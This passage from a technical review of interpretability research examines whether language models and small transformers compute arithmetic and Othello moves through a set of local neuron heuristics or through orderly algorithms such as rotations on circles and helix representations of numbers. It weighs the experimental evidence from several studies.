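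For each move, Maar worked out which rules applied, kept only the neurons labeled with those rules, and mean-ablated the layer's other neurons. If the labels were right and complete, the remaining neurons should have flipped the correct discs. They did no better than a layer with every neuron ablated, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched that few were ablated.

Maar called this "mild evidence" against the claim that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. The caution is justified because the project tested only one family of rules, with a loose threshold, and Maar had checked the code thoroughly on only one example and warned that it might contain a bug. The test was also harder to pass than the others. Singh and colleagues tested whether removing the matching neurons does damage, whereas Maar tested whether those neurons are enough by themselves. A real rule can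 still fail Maar's test if many unlabelled neurons each contribute a little. Still, the result weakens the idea that a list of readable neuron rules could replace the first half of the model.

### How language models compare quantities

Othello-GPT is a small model trained on one game. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, from June 2026, applies the same question to seven general language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The task is to say which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. An exact method needs only the sign of the margin between them:

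margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

Here r is the number and s is the size of the unit. In base 10, the margin for 110 cm and 1.2 m is about 1.96 − 2 = −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. Models made few mistakes when the margin was large. In one set of tests, accuracy was 100% when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other, but it was 75–79% when they were within a factor of about 1.6.

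The researchers compared several explanations. A model might convert both quantities to a common unit and compare the results. It might compare the numbers and the units separately and add up the two comparisons. Or it might rely on cruder cues, such as which number is larger, whatever the units. For each explanation they fitted a surrogate, a simple regression that predicts how strongly the model prefers one answer, using only the information that the explanation allows. The results for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths, as the share of variation explained, were:

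| Information given to the surrogate | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Exact margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities in a common unit | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact number difference and exact unit difference | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Both differences in coarse steps | 0.836 | 0.749 |

The close comparisons are the most informative. Between 110 cm and 1.2 m, for example, the first has the larger number but the second has the larger unit, so the two cues favor different answers. Two crude facts predict the model's preference in such cases far better than the exact margin does. Their advantage across all comparisons is less secure, because the exact margin became the best predictor overall when the researchers let the surrogates level off at large values, though it still did badly on close comparisons.

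They also trained a method to find one part of the models' activation vector that holds the number difference and another that holds the unit difference. They intervened by replacing each part with its value from a different prompt and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. For example, if the new number difference is +1 and the new unit difference is −2, the total is −1 and the model should choose the second quantity. They tested every explanation on the same cases. Predictions based on the two differences were right 89% of the time, compared with 81% for quantities in a common unit and 78% for the four original numbers and units. Guessing would give 50%.

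This experiment is evidence that the model compares numbers and units separately, but it doesn't show that the model combines the two comparisons crudely. The two differences add up to the exact margin, and the researchers used that sum to predict the answer, so a model that computed both differences precisely and added them would pass too. The evidence for heuristics therefore comes mainly from the surrogates, where coarse cues fit better than exact ones.

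The researchers warn that their methods do not identify a unique algorithm or rule out exact computation alongside the heuristics. They also looked at a version of Qwen3 that writes out its reasoning. When asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it converted the first to 45.97 mm and answered correctly.

### Why eight layers may need many rules

Readers of the 2024 Othello report replied that a bag of rules may be close to the best that such a network can do. A person would update a board after every move, but Othello-GPT can't, because information in a transformer only moves up through the layers. Suppose the model finishes its record of the board in layer 5. At the next move, that record is available to layer 6, but layer 5 can't use it to produce the new one. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board move by move would take 60 layers, one for each move in the longest game.

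The model therefore has to work on many moves at once, using partly finished boards. Maar found signs of how it does this. Within each layer, the record of the board is accurate up to some point in the game and then gets worse. Many attention heads seem to copy each square's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the square. A simplified version of this mechanism agreed with the real attention layers on 82% of occupied squares. Unlike neuron 421, the mechanism does much the same thing across large areas of the board.

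The readers also pointed out that a general rule might take up as many neurons as separate rules do. The model must check every square in a single pass, so it would need a copy of the general rule for each place on the board.

This argument makes a bag of rules less surprising, but nobody has proved that eight layers are too few for a neater solution. A network with fixed depth can also do more than react to simple patterns. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, represents future optimal moves internally and relies on these representations in some positions.

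### When a list of rules is an algorithm

Circuit complexity, the branch of computer science that studies computation by fixed networks of simple parts, suggests a stronger reply. Consider adding two binary numbers. The school method works from right to left and carries as it goes, so each carry waits for the one before. But a circuit can compute all the carries at the same time, with this rule:

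*There is a carry into position i if both digits are 1 at some lower position j, and every position between j and i has at least one 1.*

In 0011 + 0101 (3 + 5), both numbers end in 1, which produces a carry into the second position from the right. In the second and third positions, only one of the two numbers has a 1, so the same pair of final digits also produces carries into the third and fourth. The circuit computes all three carries at once, and the answer is 1000, or 8.

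Written out for 16-digit numbers, this becomes 136 conditions, one for each pair of positions. Together they are an exact algorithm for addition, and one sentence can describe them all. But a researcher who examined the circuit one part at a time would find 136 local rules, each responding to its own pattern, and might well call them a bag of heuristics.

Computer scientists have a formal version of this idea. A circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so solving a problem at every size takes a family of circuits, one for each size. If the circuits could be completely different from each other, the family could store the answers, even to problems that no program can solve. Computer scientists therefore often require the family to be uniform, meaning that a single program can generate every circuit in it. By analogy, a set of rules counts as an algorithm if a short description generates all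 of them, however many there are.

"Heuristic" can be too broad a word to mark this difference. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a forum post, defines a heuristic as a simple, local and interpretable function that a network learns from its training data and whose output later layers can use. The carry rules above would fit that definition if a network learned them, so the useful question is how the rules relate to each other. To help answer it, researchers can look for the shortest description that generates the rules, test the model on inputs unlike its training data, and change an intermediate value to see what happens.

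### The shortest description

The legal-move half of Othello-GPT does fairly well on this test. A short program can list all 1,036 patterns by looping over every square, direction and possible line length. Neurons in three layers detect three-quarters of these patterns almost perfectly, so the short description predicts much of what those layers contain.

The half that computes the board is harder to describe compactly. Neuron 421 checks whether two squares are occupied but ignores their colour, a shortcut that the rules of Othello give no reason to expect. Maar tried and failed to describe the flipping neurons with one regular scheme. A description of this half might need a separate entry for each neuron, including its typical mistakes.

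A proper test would replace the neurons with rules from a short program and check that the model still makes the same predictions and the same errors. Singh and colleagues came closest when they replaced well-described neurons with the decision trees that described them, and the model's accuracy stayed high. But they fitted each tree separately, and hundreds of separate trees are not a short description. By contrast, for small transformers trained on modular addition, a few lines of trigonometry describe most of the computation.

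### Inputs outside the training data

Li and colleagues retrained the model without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate on ordinary test games was still only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised sequences. They also edited the model's internal board into positions that no legal game can reach, and its predictions averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit.

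Both results rule out a table of memorised games, but neither distinguishes an algorithm from a bag of local rules. A neuron that detects one diagonal pattern works just as well when the rest of the board is strange, and the remaining three openings still provide many examples of each pattern. A larger board would be the most telling test, because a general method should carry over to it and rules tied to particular squares should not. Researchers can't run this test on Othello-GPT because it has tokens for only 60 squares.

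In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained their own Othello models, then trained them further on new tasks, using small sets of examples in which the right answer depended only on the board. If a model had learned the board in a way that carried over to new tasks, it should treat two games alike when they reach the same position, and tell different positions apart. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their transformer scored 0.70 for treating matching positions alike and 0.62 for telling different ones apart. A transformer with no previous Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

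The models tended to group different boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong while still producing a board with the correct legal moves. They concluded that the models rely on heuristics suited to the original task. By contrast, Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, studied seven language models and concluded that such models do learn the layout of the board. Both findings can be right, because a model can contain a record of the board without using it in a new task. On this test, Othello-GPT generalises well to new games, but similar models do not transfer what they have learned to new questions about the board.

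### Changing an intermediate value

If a model works in steps, changing the result of one step should change everything that depends on it, in the way the algorithm predicts. Edits by Li, Nanda and their colleagues show that the board record in Othello-GPT passes this test well. Singh and colleagues also checked for a second copy of this record. They erased the directions their probes had used to read the board and trained new probes on what was left, but the new probes did no better than chance. The rules that choose moves therefore seem to share one record of the board, as the steps of an algorithm would, although linear probes could have missed another copy.

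Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the model often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than its fully correct representation of the board. They suggested that it also has simpler circuits for the endgame, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. But edits to the board representation still worked in late positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the model was using that representation as well.

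The computation of the board itself looks less like a series of steps. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the colour of a disc in a middle layer, but the next layer changed it back, and they had to repeat the edit in several layers before it lasted. A single edit would be enough in an algorithm that works out each square once and then relies on the result. In this model, later layers continue to add evidence from the list of moves, which is also how the model recovers when neuron 421 is wrong.

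## The rival account of addition as rotation on circles

The idea that language models add by rotation comes from research on much smaller networks trained only on modular addition. Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. These small networks are the standard example of researchers recovering an algorithm from trained weights.

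### Modular addition in small transformers

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training, and the network eventually got nearly all the others right. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then works as follows:

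1. It represents the two numbers by cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine.
3. For each candidate answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It does this on five circles with different values of k and adds up the results.

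Any single circle barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the closest wrong answer, which scores 0.998. But the wrong answers that score close to 1 differ from circle to circle, so only the right answer scores well on all five.

The evidence for this account is unusually strong. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a short trigonometric formula with a single value of k. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons with their formulas, the loss (the measure of error used in training) rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. When they kept only the five key frequencies in the logits, the loss was 70% lower than the full network's.

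Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the Clock algorithm. Its second step multiplies one number's cosine by the other's, which attention can do. When they fixed the attention weights to prevent this, the network learned a different method, which they called Pizza. A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line, or "slice", the midpoint is on.

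The method fails when the two points are opposite each other. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The score for candidate c therefore has an extra factor that shrinks as the points move apart:

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This formula explained about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's logits on each of its main circles, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The network makes up for the blind spots by using several circles. With only one circle left in place, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

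Even this simple task had many solutions. Zhong and colleagues found circular number codes, by their strict criterion, in only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained and 6–12% of those with two to four layers. They left the other solutions for later work.

Researchers also disagree about whether Clock and Pizza are different. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They studied all the neurons that shared a frequency as a group, rather than one at a time. In both networks, the inputs to each group formed nearly the same flat disc, the pattern Pizza predicts. They concluded that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, does not arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*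 (2025) treats both as approximate forms of the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number's remainders after several divisions can identify the number. So researchers still dispute how even the best-understood networks combine the two numbers, though the circles, and the way several of them together pick out one answer, are much less controversial.

### Numbers on a helix

A language model learns from ordinary text and has to add numbers without a fixed modulus. According to *Close enough?* (2026), Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that language models represent numbers partly by Fourier features, the sine and cosine of the number for a given period. With a period of 10, for example, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 have the same values. Features with long periods encoded the approximate size of an answer, and those with short periods encoded its remainder after division by the period.

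Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, turned this into an explicit formula. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. They proposed that each model represents a number a as

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

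The list in brackets has nine entries: the number itself and a cosine and sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C, fitted to the model's activations, converts the list into a vector in the residual stream. With a single period, the numbers would lie on an ordinary helix, like a spring, because they would go round a circle while moving along a line.

Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods partly by judgement. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out when they looked for repeating patterns in GPT-J's activations, although the peak at 2 disappeared when they added one more number to the 360 in the analysis. They chose 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

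Peaks of this kind are weak evidence by themselves. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a larger peak at 10 than a transformer trained on the same text. Yet a linear probe did well at reading a number's last digit from the transformer's number vectors and no better than chance on the LSTM's. A peak shows only that numbers ending in 4, for example, differ on average from numbers ending in 5. If the numbers within each group vary enough, the groups still overlap and later layers can't easily separate them.

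Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore tested whether GPT-J uses the helix. They patched the first number's activation from one addition prompt into a prompt with a different first number, but used the helix formula's approximation instead of the activation itself. They then measured how much the logit of the first prompt's answer rose. For comparison, they used an approximation from principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the activations vary most. Both approximations had nine dimensions. The table gives the rise at the best layer for each task, with the effect of patching in the whole activation for reference:

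| Task | Whole activation | PCA | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the full effect and clearly beat PCA. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula is not so flexible that it fits any data. But the helix did worse than PCA on division, multiplication and the equation. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models may also represent numbers in other ways that those tasks need.

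They also suggested why a model would use circles when it could represent numbers on a line and add lengths. A line fitted GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but adding positions on that line gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. A small error in position on the line can turn 14 into 15, whereas those two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2.

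### How GPT-J combines the two numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced four steps through GPT-J's 28 layers:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own positions.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLP layers from 14 to 18 use them to build helix(a + b), with some help from a few heads.
4. The MLP layers from 19 to 27, with a few more heads, convert helix(a + b) into logits for the answer.

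The best evidence for the third step is how well helix(a + b) fits the activation at the last position. At some layers, this nine-part formula approximated that activation better than PCA with 27 dimensions did, again judged by patching. The outputs of layers 14 to 18 matched helix(a + b) more and more closely, and they affected the answer mainly through later layers. From layer 19, the MLPs had a larger direct effect on the logits.

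The account is less complete for single neurons. When Kantamneni and Tegmark mean-ablated all but 4,587 of GPT-J's neurons, about 1% of the total, the model still got 80% of the test prompts right. They described the input to each remaining neuron as a sum of waves in a, b and a + b, with the same four periods. When they replaced the real inputs with these descriptions, the model kept about 75% of the accuracy it had with the real ones. That is a good result for thousands of neurons at once, but each description had 27 adjustable numbers, so the fit is much looser than that of the formulas for the modular-addition network.

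Kantamneni and Tegmark could not show how the neurons turn helix(a) and helix(b) into helix(a + b). They suspected that the neurons use the same trigonometric identities as the Clock algorithm, but couldn't find that calculation in the model. Calling the model's method a "Clock" therefore goes beyond what they demonstrated. Their experiments show a representation of the two numbers as input and of their sum as output, but several procedures could compute one from the other.

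The evidence was also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, where helix(a + b) had a smaller effect on the answer. Of the three models, this one is the most similar to the model in which Nikankin and colleagues studied heuristic neurons in most detail. Kantamneni and Tegmark thought Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because its MLP layers have a different design.

### Working through 6 + 8

A simplified calculation shows how circles can pick out one number. Suppose the model has represented 14, the sum of 6 and 8, on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and gives every candidate answer c the score

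S(c) = cos(2π(14 − c)/2) + cos(2π(14 − c)/5) + cos(2π(14 − c)/10) + cos(2π(14 − c)/100)

Each term is 1 if c is at the same point as 14 on that circle, and −1 if it is on the opposite side. The scores for a few candidates are:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **4.00** |
| 15 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | **1.12** |
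| 16 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | **1.49** |
| 24 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | **3.81** |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | **2.00** |
| 114 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **4.00** |

The short periods distinguish 14 from its neighbours, and the period of 100 distinguishes it from distant numbers with the same last digit. A real model gives the circles unequal weights, and its helix also includes a straight line. The simple version still makes two predictions.

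The rotation account predicts that the most likely mistakes are 10 away from the right answer. If the right answer is 14, for example, 24 and 4 have the same score, which is the closest to 14's. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. A failure to carry could also make an answer 10 too low, but such errors were not significantly more common when the ones digits added up to more than 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the preference for low answers to a general downward slope in the logits.

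However, these errors do not favour circles over heuristics, because a model that combined a rule for "ends in 4" with a slightly too wide range rule would also confuse 14 with 24. The pattern may differ in longer sums. *Close enough?* reports that Wen and colleagues found that errors in sums of up to ten digits tend to be off by one, because noise pushes a carry signal over a digit boundary.

The other prediction is that 14 and 114 tie on the circles. All four periods divide 100, so adding 100 to a number returns it to the same point on every circle. Something else, such as the straight line in the helix, must normally distinguish the two numbers. If an experiment copied only the circles from one prompt to another, the model might answer 114 instead of 14.

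### Six months after August

In May 2026, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues published an experiment of nearly this kind in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and found that it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Although earlier research had shown that language models represent months on a circle of 12 and weekdays on a circle of 7, the model doesn't answer by moving six places round the circle of months, as the small networks do in modular addition.

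The model's errors were an early hint that it wasn't rotating around a circle of months. If it were, its accuracy shouldn't depend on whether the answer fell in the next year. But it got every months question right when the sum was 12 or less, 68% when the sum was between 13 and 24, and 31% when it was higher.

Feucht and colleagues looked for where the model does the addition by searching for a few directions in the residual stream that carry one piece of information. Their method, distributed alignment search, trains these directions (at most 16 out of 4,096 dimensions) so that swapping the activation along them changes the answer in a specified way. Suppose the main prompt asks for two months after April, and the activation along these directions is replaced with the one from "six months after October". If the directions hold the starting month, the model should answer December, which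 is two months after October.

Just before the MLP in layer 18, such swaps of the starting point or the number of steps worked 93–99% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Just after that MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, but swaps of the answer now worked. This suggests the layer-18 MLP combines the two inputs. In plain addition, the two numbers were harder to separate, and swaps worked 62–64% of the time, but the result again became available after the same MLP. The circle of months did not reappear at the last position until layers 22 to 25, so the model can't have been rotating around it in layer 18.

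This location agrees with other evidence. Nikankin and colleagues could read Llama 3's answers from layer 16 onwards. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained probes on an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, which identified both sums and carries almost perfectly by layer 19. But a probe can find information that the model never uses, so Yan's result doesn't show that the model carries digits.

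### Moving a sum from one task to another

Feucht and colleagues then tested whether the months task produces the same kind of sum as ordinary addition. If it does, copying the relevant part of the activation from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated months question should make the model answer "February", the month for 14, whatever the question was. For months, these swaps worked about as often as the model normally answers correctly. For weekdays and hours, they worked at least 40% of the time.

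They also copied in the other direction, from questions about months to addition prompts. When they copied from "six months after August", the model answered 14, although that question mentions neither 14 nor 8. The model also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. It gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60% of cases and never answered with a month.

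This experiment also showed that many errors arose after the addition, when the model converted the sum to a month. When the model gave the wrong month, as it did when asked for the month twenty months after October, the swap still revealed the right sum (30 in this case) 63% of the time.

Feucht and colleagues call the extra 100 an "echo". A swap from "six months after August" made both 14 and 114 more likely, and some swaps made the larger number the top answer. They suggest that month problems never require a hundreds digit, so the copied activation doesn't specify one. The tie in the 6 + 8 calculation is also a reason to expect the echo, because the relevant periods for months were 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and 100 is the smallest number that all five divide. Moving 100 places round a circle of 12 would not return to the same month, so the echo is also evidence that the model adds in base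 10.

Feucht and colleagues tested the circles more directly by training probes to read them in ordinary addition, then using the probes' directions to change the sum in the other tasks. For "four months after March", moving the circles from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked on average, but only when they scaled the changed values to ten times the originals, and it largely failed on some prompts, including "three months after January". The circles they changed influence the answer, but the later layers evidently use other information too.

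### The 28 neurons in layer 18

Most of the layer-18 MLP's contribution to addition seems to come from a few neurons. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP, whose output vectors point strongly into the directions that hold the answer to an addition problem. Using the same threshold, they found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, all of them among the 28 except one hours neuron. So the tasks share one set of neurons, but not every neuron matters in every task. The neurons missing from the months and weekdays sets all had longer periods, which matter less for small sums.

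The researchers tested the set by zeroing the 28 neurons and, separately, by zeroing every other neuron in the same MLP:

| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 kept | The 28 zeroed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, up to 7 days ahead | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition, numbers up to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

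These are large effects for so few neurons. But the other 31 layers stayed intact, so the 28 neurons account for most of one layer's contribution, not the whole calculation. Accuracy also stayed well above chance without them, which means other parts of the model can sometimes get the answer. When only the 28 remained in their layer, most of the new addition errors involved two large numbers, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold missed some neurons with long periods.

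The result mostly held for reworded questions, with one clear exception. On an hours question about a flight, normal accuracy was only 39%. Keeping only the 28 neurons lowered it to 20%, and removing them lowered it to 23%, so in that wording the rest of the layer mattered about as much as those neurons did.

The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The activation of a neuron in the period-5 group repeats whenever the sum rises by 5, and its output vector points into the plane of the period-5 circle. For "four hours after 18:00", each neuron in a group contributes an arrow in the plane of that group's circle, and the sum of these arrows, rather than any single arrow, points roughly at the position of 22.

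The neurons also offer a possible answer to the question Kantamneni and Tegmark left open. In Llama's MLP layers, a neuron's activation is the product of two factors, each of which depends on the input differently. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one factor depends mainly on the starting time and the other mainly on the number of hours to add. For example, one neuron's first factor responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The Clock's trigonometric identities require products of this kind. However, the factors don't separate the inputs this way in plain addition, where both factors respond to both of the numbers being added in all 28 neurons.

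Two neurons have a period of 2, one for odd sums and one for even sums. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed just these two, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours. The 6 + 8 calculation shows why, since removing the period-2 term shrinks the lead of 14 over 15 from 2.88 to 0.88.

Several parts of the mechanism are unexplained. Feucht and colleagues did not trace how later layers turn 14 into February. Their results for weekdays also imply inconsistent numbering, since swaps between tasks only make sense if Monday counts as 5, but changing the circles worked best with Saturday as 0. They call this "messy" and do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days. They studied only one model, and only questions that count forwards.

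### What the circles leave to the heuristics

Much of this fits the findings of Nikankin and colleagues, whose types of heuristic already included remainders. The two papers disagree about whether something more orderly underlies the individual rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that a compact formula describes how the models represent the numbers and the sum, and that building the sum's representation from those of the numbers is an algorithm.

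Feucht and colleagues strengthen that claim for Llama. They find that one group of neurons adds months, hours and plain numbers, and that a sum from one task works in another. There would be no particular reason to expect this if the model had a list of separate rules for separate patterns. In the months task, the model first computes a number and later layers convert it to a month, so changing the number changes the month as expected. This counts against the idea that Llama's addition is only an unordered collection of rules.

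The model still makes mistakes, so the circles do not show that the algorithm is exact. The evidence for circles also covers a smaller range of problems, since both studies of language models used numbers up to about 100, while the heuristics experiments went up to 300. Kantamneni and Tegmark saw an abrupt change in GPT-J's number vectors at 100, and took it as a sign that the model represents three-digit numbers differently.

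For multiplication and division, the heuristic account has no detailed rival. Adding two angles gives the angle of a sum, but not of a product. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model could represent it on a circle of 10, but would need some operation other than rotation to compute it. The patching results also suggest that the helix misses something, since it recovered only 66% of the full effect for a × 1.5, compared with 85% for PCA. Yan found that a probe trained to read the hundreds digit of sums was right more than 80% of the time on products, so the operations may well represent their results in similar ways. But that similarity is weak evidence of how the model computes a product, and the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues labelled are still the more detailed evidence on that question.

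## Whether the heuristics come from looking at single neurons

Kantamneni and Tegmark described the addition neurons in GPT-J as sums of waves, while Nikankin and colleagues described similar neurons in Llama 3 as rules. Both descriptions can be right, because a wave with a threshold can look exactly like a rule. The "bag of heuristics" may therefore come partly from studying neurons one at a time, since each neuron would look like a fragment even if many neurons carried out one orderly calculation together.

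### One neuron, two descriptions

Take an idealised neuron whose activation depends only on the sum s:

activation = ReLU(cos(2π(s − 4)/5) − 0.5)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. The cosine repeats every time s rises by 5, so five cases cover every sum:

| Remainder when s is divided by 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
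| Activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The neuron fires only when the result is 4, 9, 14, 19 and so on. The program that Nikankin and colleagues used to match neurons to rules would give it a perfect score for "result leaves remainder 4 when divided by 5", while a researcher looking for circular representations of numbers would describe the same firing pattern as a wave with period 5.

Now add four more neurons, tuned to remainders 0, 1, 2 and 3, and let each neuron's output vector point at its own remainder's place on a circle. Exactly one of the five fires for any sum, and together they write

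0.5 × [cos(2πs/5), sin(2πs/5)]

This is the sum's position on the circle with period 5, scaled by one half. The five separate remainder rules add up to one Fourier feature, which a researcher who labels the neurons one by one will miss, finding only the rules.

The two descriptions differ slightly on the output side. A strict remainder rule raises only the answers that leave remainder 4. If later layers read the circle as in the rotation account, the wave neuron adds 0.50 to those answers, adds 0.15 to answers with remainder 3 or 0, and subtracts 0.40 from the others. Du and colleagues had uneven success in changing one final digit into another, which may reflect this kind of grading.

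A neuron can get more than one label even without any waves. The matching program gave neuron 3168 in layer 30 two labels, one for results with the digits 005 and one for results from 4 to 6. The neuron's highest-scoring number tokens are "5", "005" and "05", so both labels probably describe a single preference for 5. Naganna and colleagues found that the neurons shared by equations, word problems and code consistently keep the same types of heuristic in all three. This stability doesn't rule out waves, because a wave would also keep its period.

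### Sums from 250 to 280

Range rules are easier to tell apart from waves. Suppose a neuron is a wave of period 100 tuned to results from 150 to 180:

activation = ReLU(cos(2π(s − 165)/100) − 0.58)

It fires from 150 to 180, but because its pattern repeats every 100, it must also fire from 50 to 80, from 250 to 280, and so on. A true range rule can fire from 150 to 180 without firing in any of those other ranges.

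The matching procedure already separates the two to some extent. With operands up to 300, only about 18% of this wave's highest activations fall between 150 and 180, far below the 60% needed for the range label. The wave would still get a label, because at least 90% of its highest activations match the rule "tens digit is 6". So waves of period 100 may have been labeled as digit-pattern heuristics, and are less likely to have been labeled as ranges.

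This makes it less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the program's labels for rules about the result also depend on which answers the neuron promotes. A neuron that fires in every window but promotes only the answers from 150 to 180 would still get the range label. Plotting the activations alone for all sums from 0 to 600 would settle the question.

A genuine range neuron would be a problem for the whole helix formula, not only for a single wave. Each wave in the formula has the same value at 65, 165 and 265, and the value of the formula's straight line at 165 is the average of its values at 65 and 265. So a neuron that compares a weighted sum of these terms with a threshold can't fire at 165 unless it also fires at 65 or 265. A neuron that fires only from 150 to 180 must use information that the formula leaves out, or combine the formula's terms in a more complicated way. Neurons in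 Llama multiply two factors together, which could get around this restriction.

The informative ranges are in the middle, because a neuron that fires for all results above 900 needs only the straight line and a threshold. The problems must also include sums at least 100 above the range and sums at least 100 below it. In the language-model studies that support the circles, the sums never reached 250.

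### Groups of neurons for single digits

Baeumel and colleagues found separate groups of neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds digits, and they suggest that many heuristic neurons are parts of these groups. In each of ten layers of Llama3-8B, they took the 20 neurons most sensitive to each digit position and plotted their average activation against the digits of the two numbers. Neuron 136 in layer 19, from the ones group, was active for even results. Neuron 2705 in layer 23, from the hundreds group, was active for results from 900 to 999. Nikankin and colleagues would call these a modulo rule and a range rule, whereas in Baeumel and colleagues' account each neuron carries part of the information about one digit of the answer.

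Baeumel and colleagues present this as a small, qualitative study, and their choice of neurons favours the result because they looked only at those that best separate single-digit sums. A neuron that fires for values from 150 to 180 would tend to rank lower by that measure.

Sums with a carry, which were missing from their main data, could separate the two accounts. Without a carry, both accounts predict the same responses. In 347 + 235 = 582, the tens digits add up to 7, but the tens digit of the result is 8. A neuron that adds the tens digits independently should respond as it does to other sums of 4 + 3, while one that detects a property of the result should respond as it does to other results with an 8 in that place.

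One follow-up experiment did involve carrying. Baeumel and colleagues ran the model on 347 + 231, which equals 578, but replaced the activations of the neurons in the ones group with those from 347 + 415, where the ones digits sum to 12. The answer should become 582 if the group also passes on the carry, and 572 if it supplies only the last digit. Across 200 such pairs, the probability of the answer without the carry rose much more than that of the answer with it. The ones group therefore supplies little beyond the last digit, and the carry must come from somewhere the study didn't identify.

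So the digit groups are a more orderly description than a list of rules, but they account for only part of column addition. They are also compatible with the circles, because a position on a circle of period 10 also represents a last digit.

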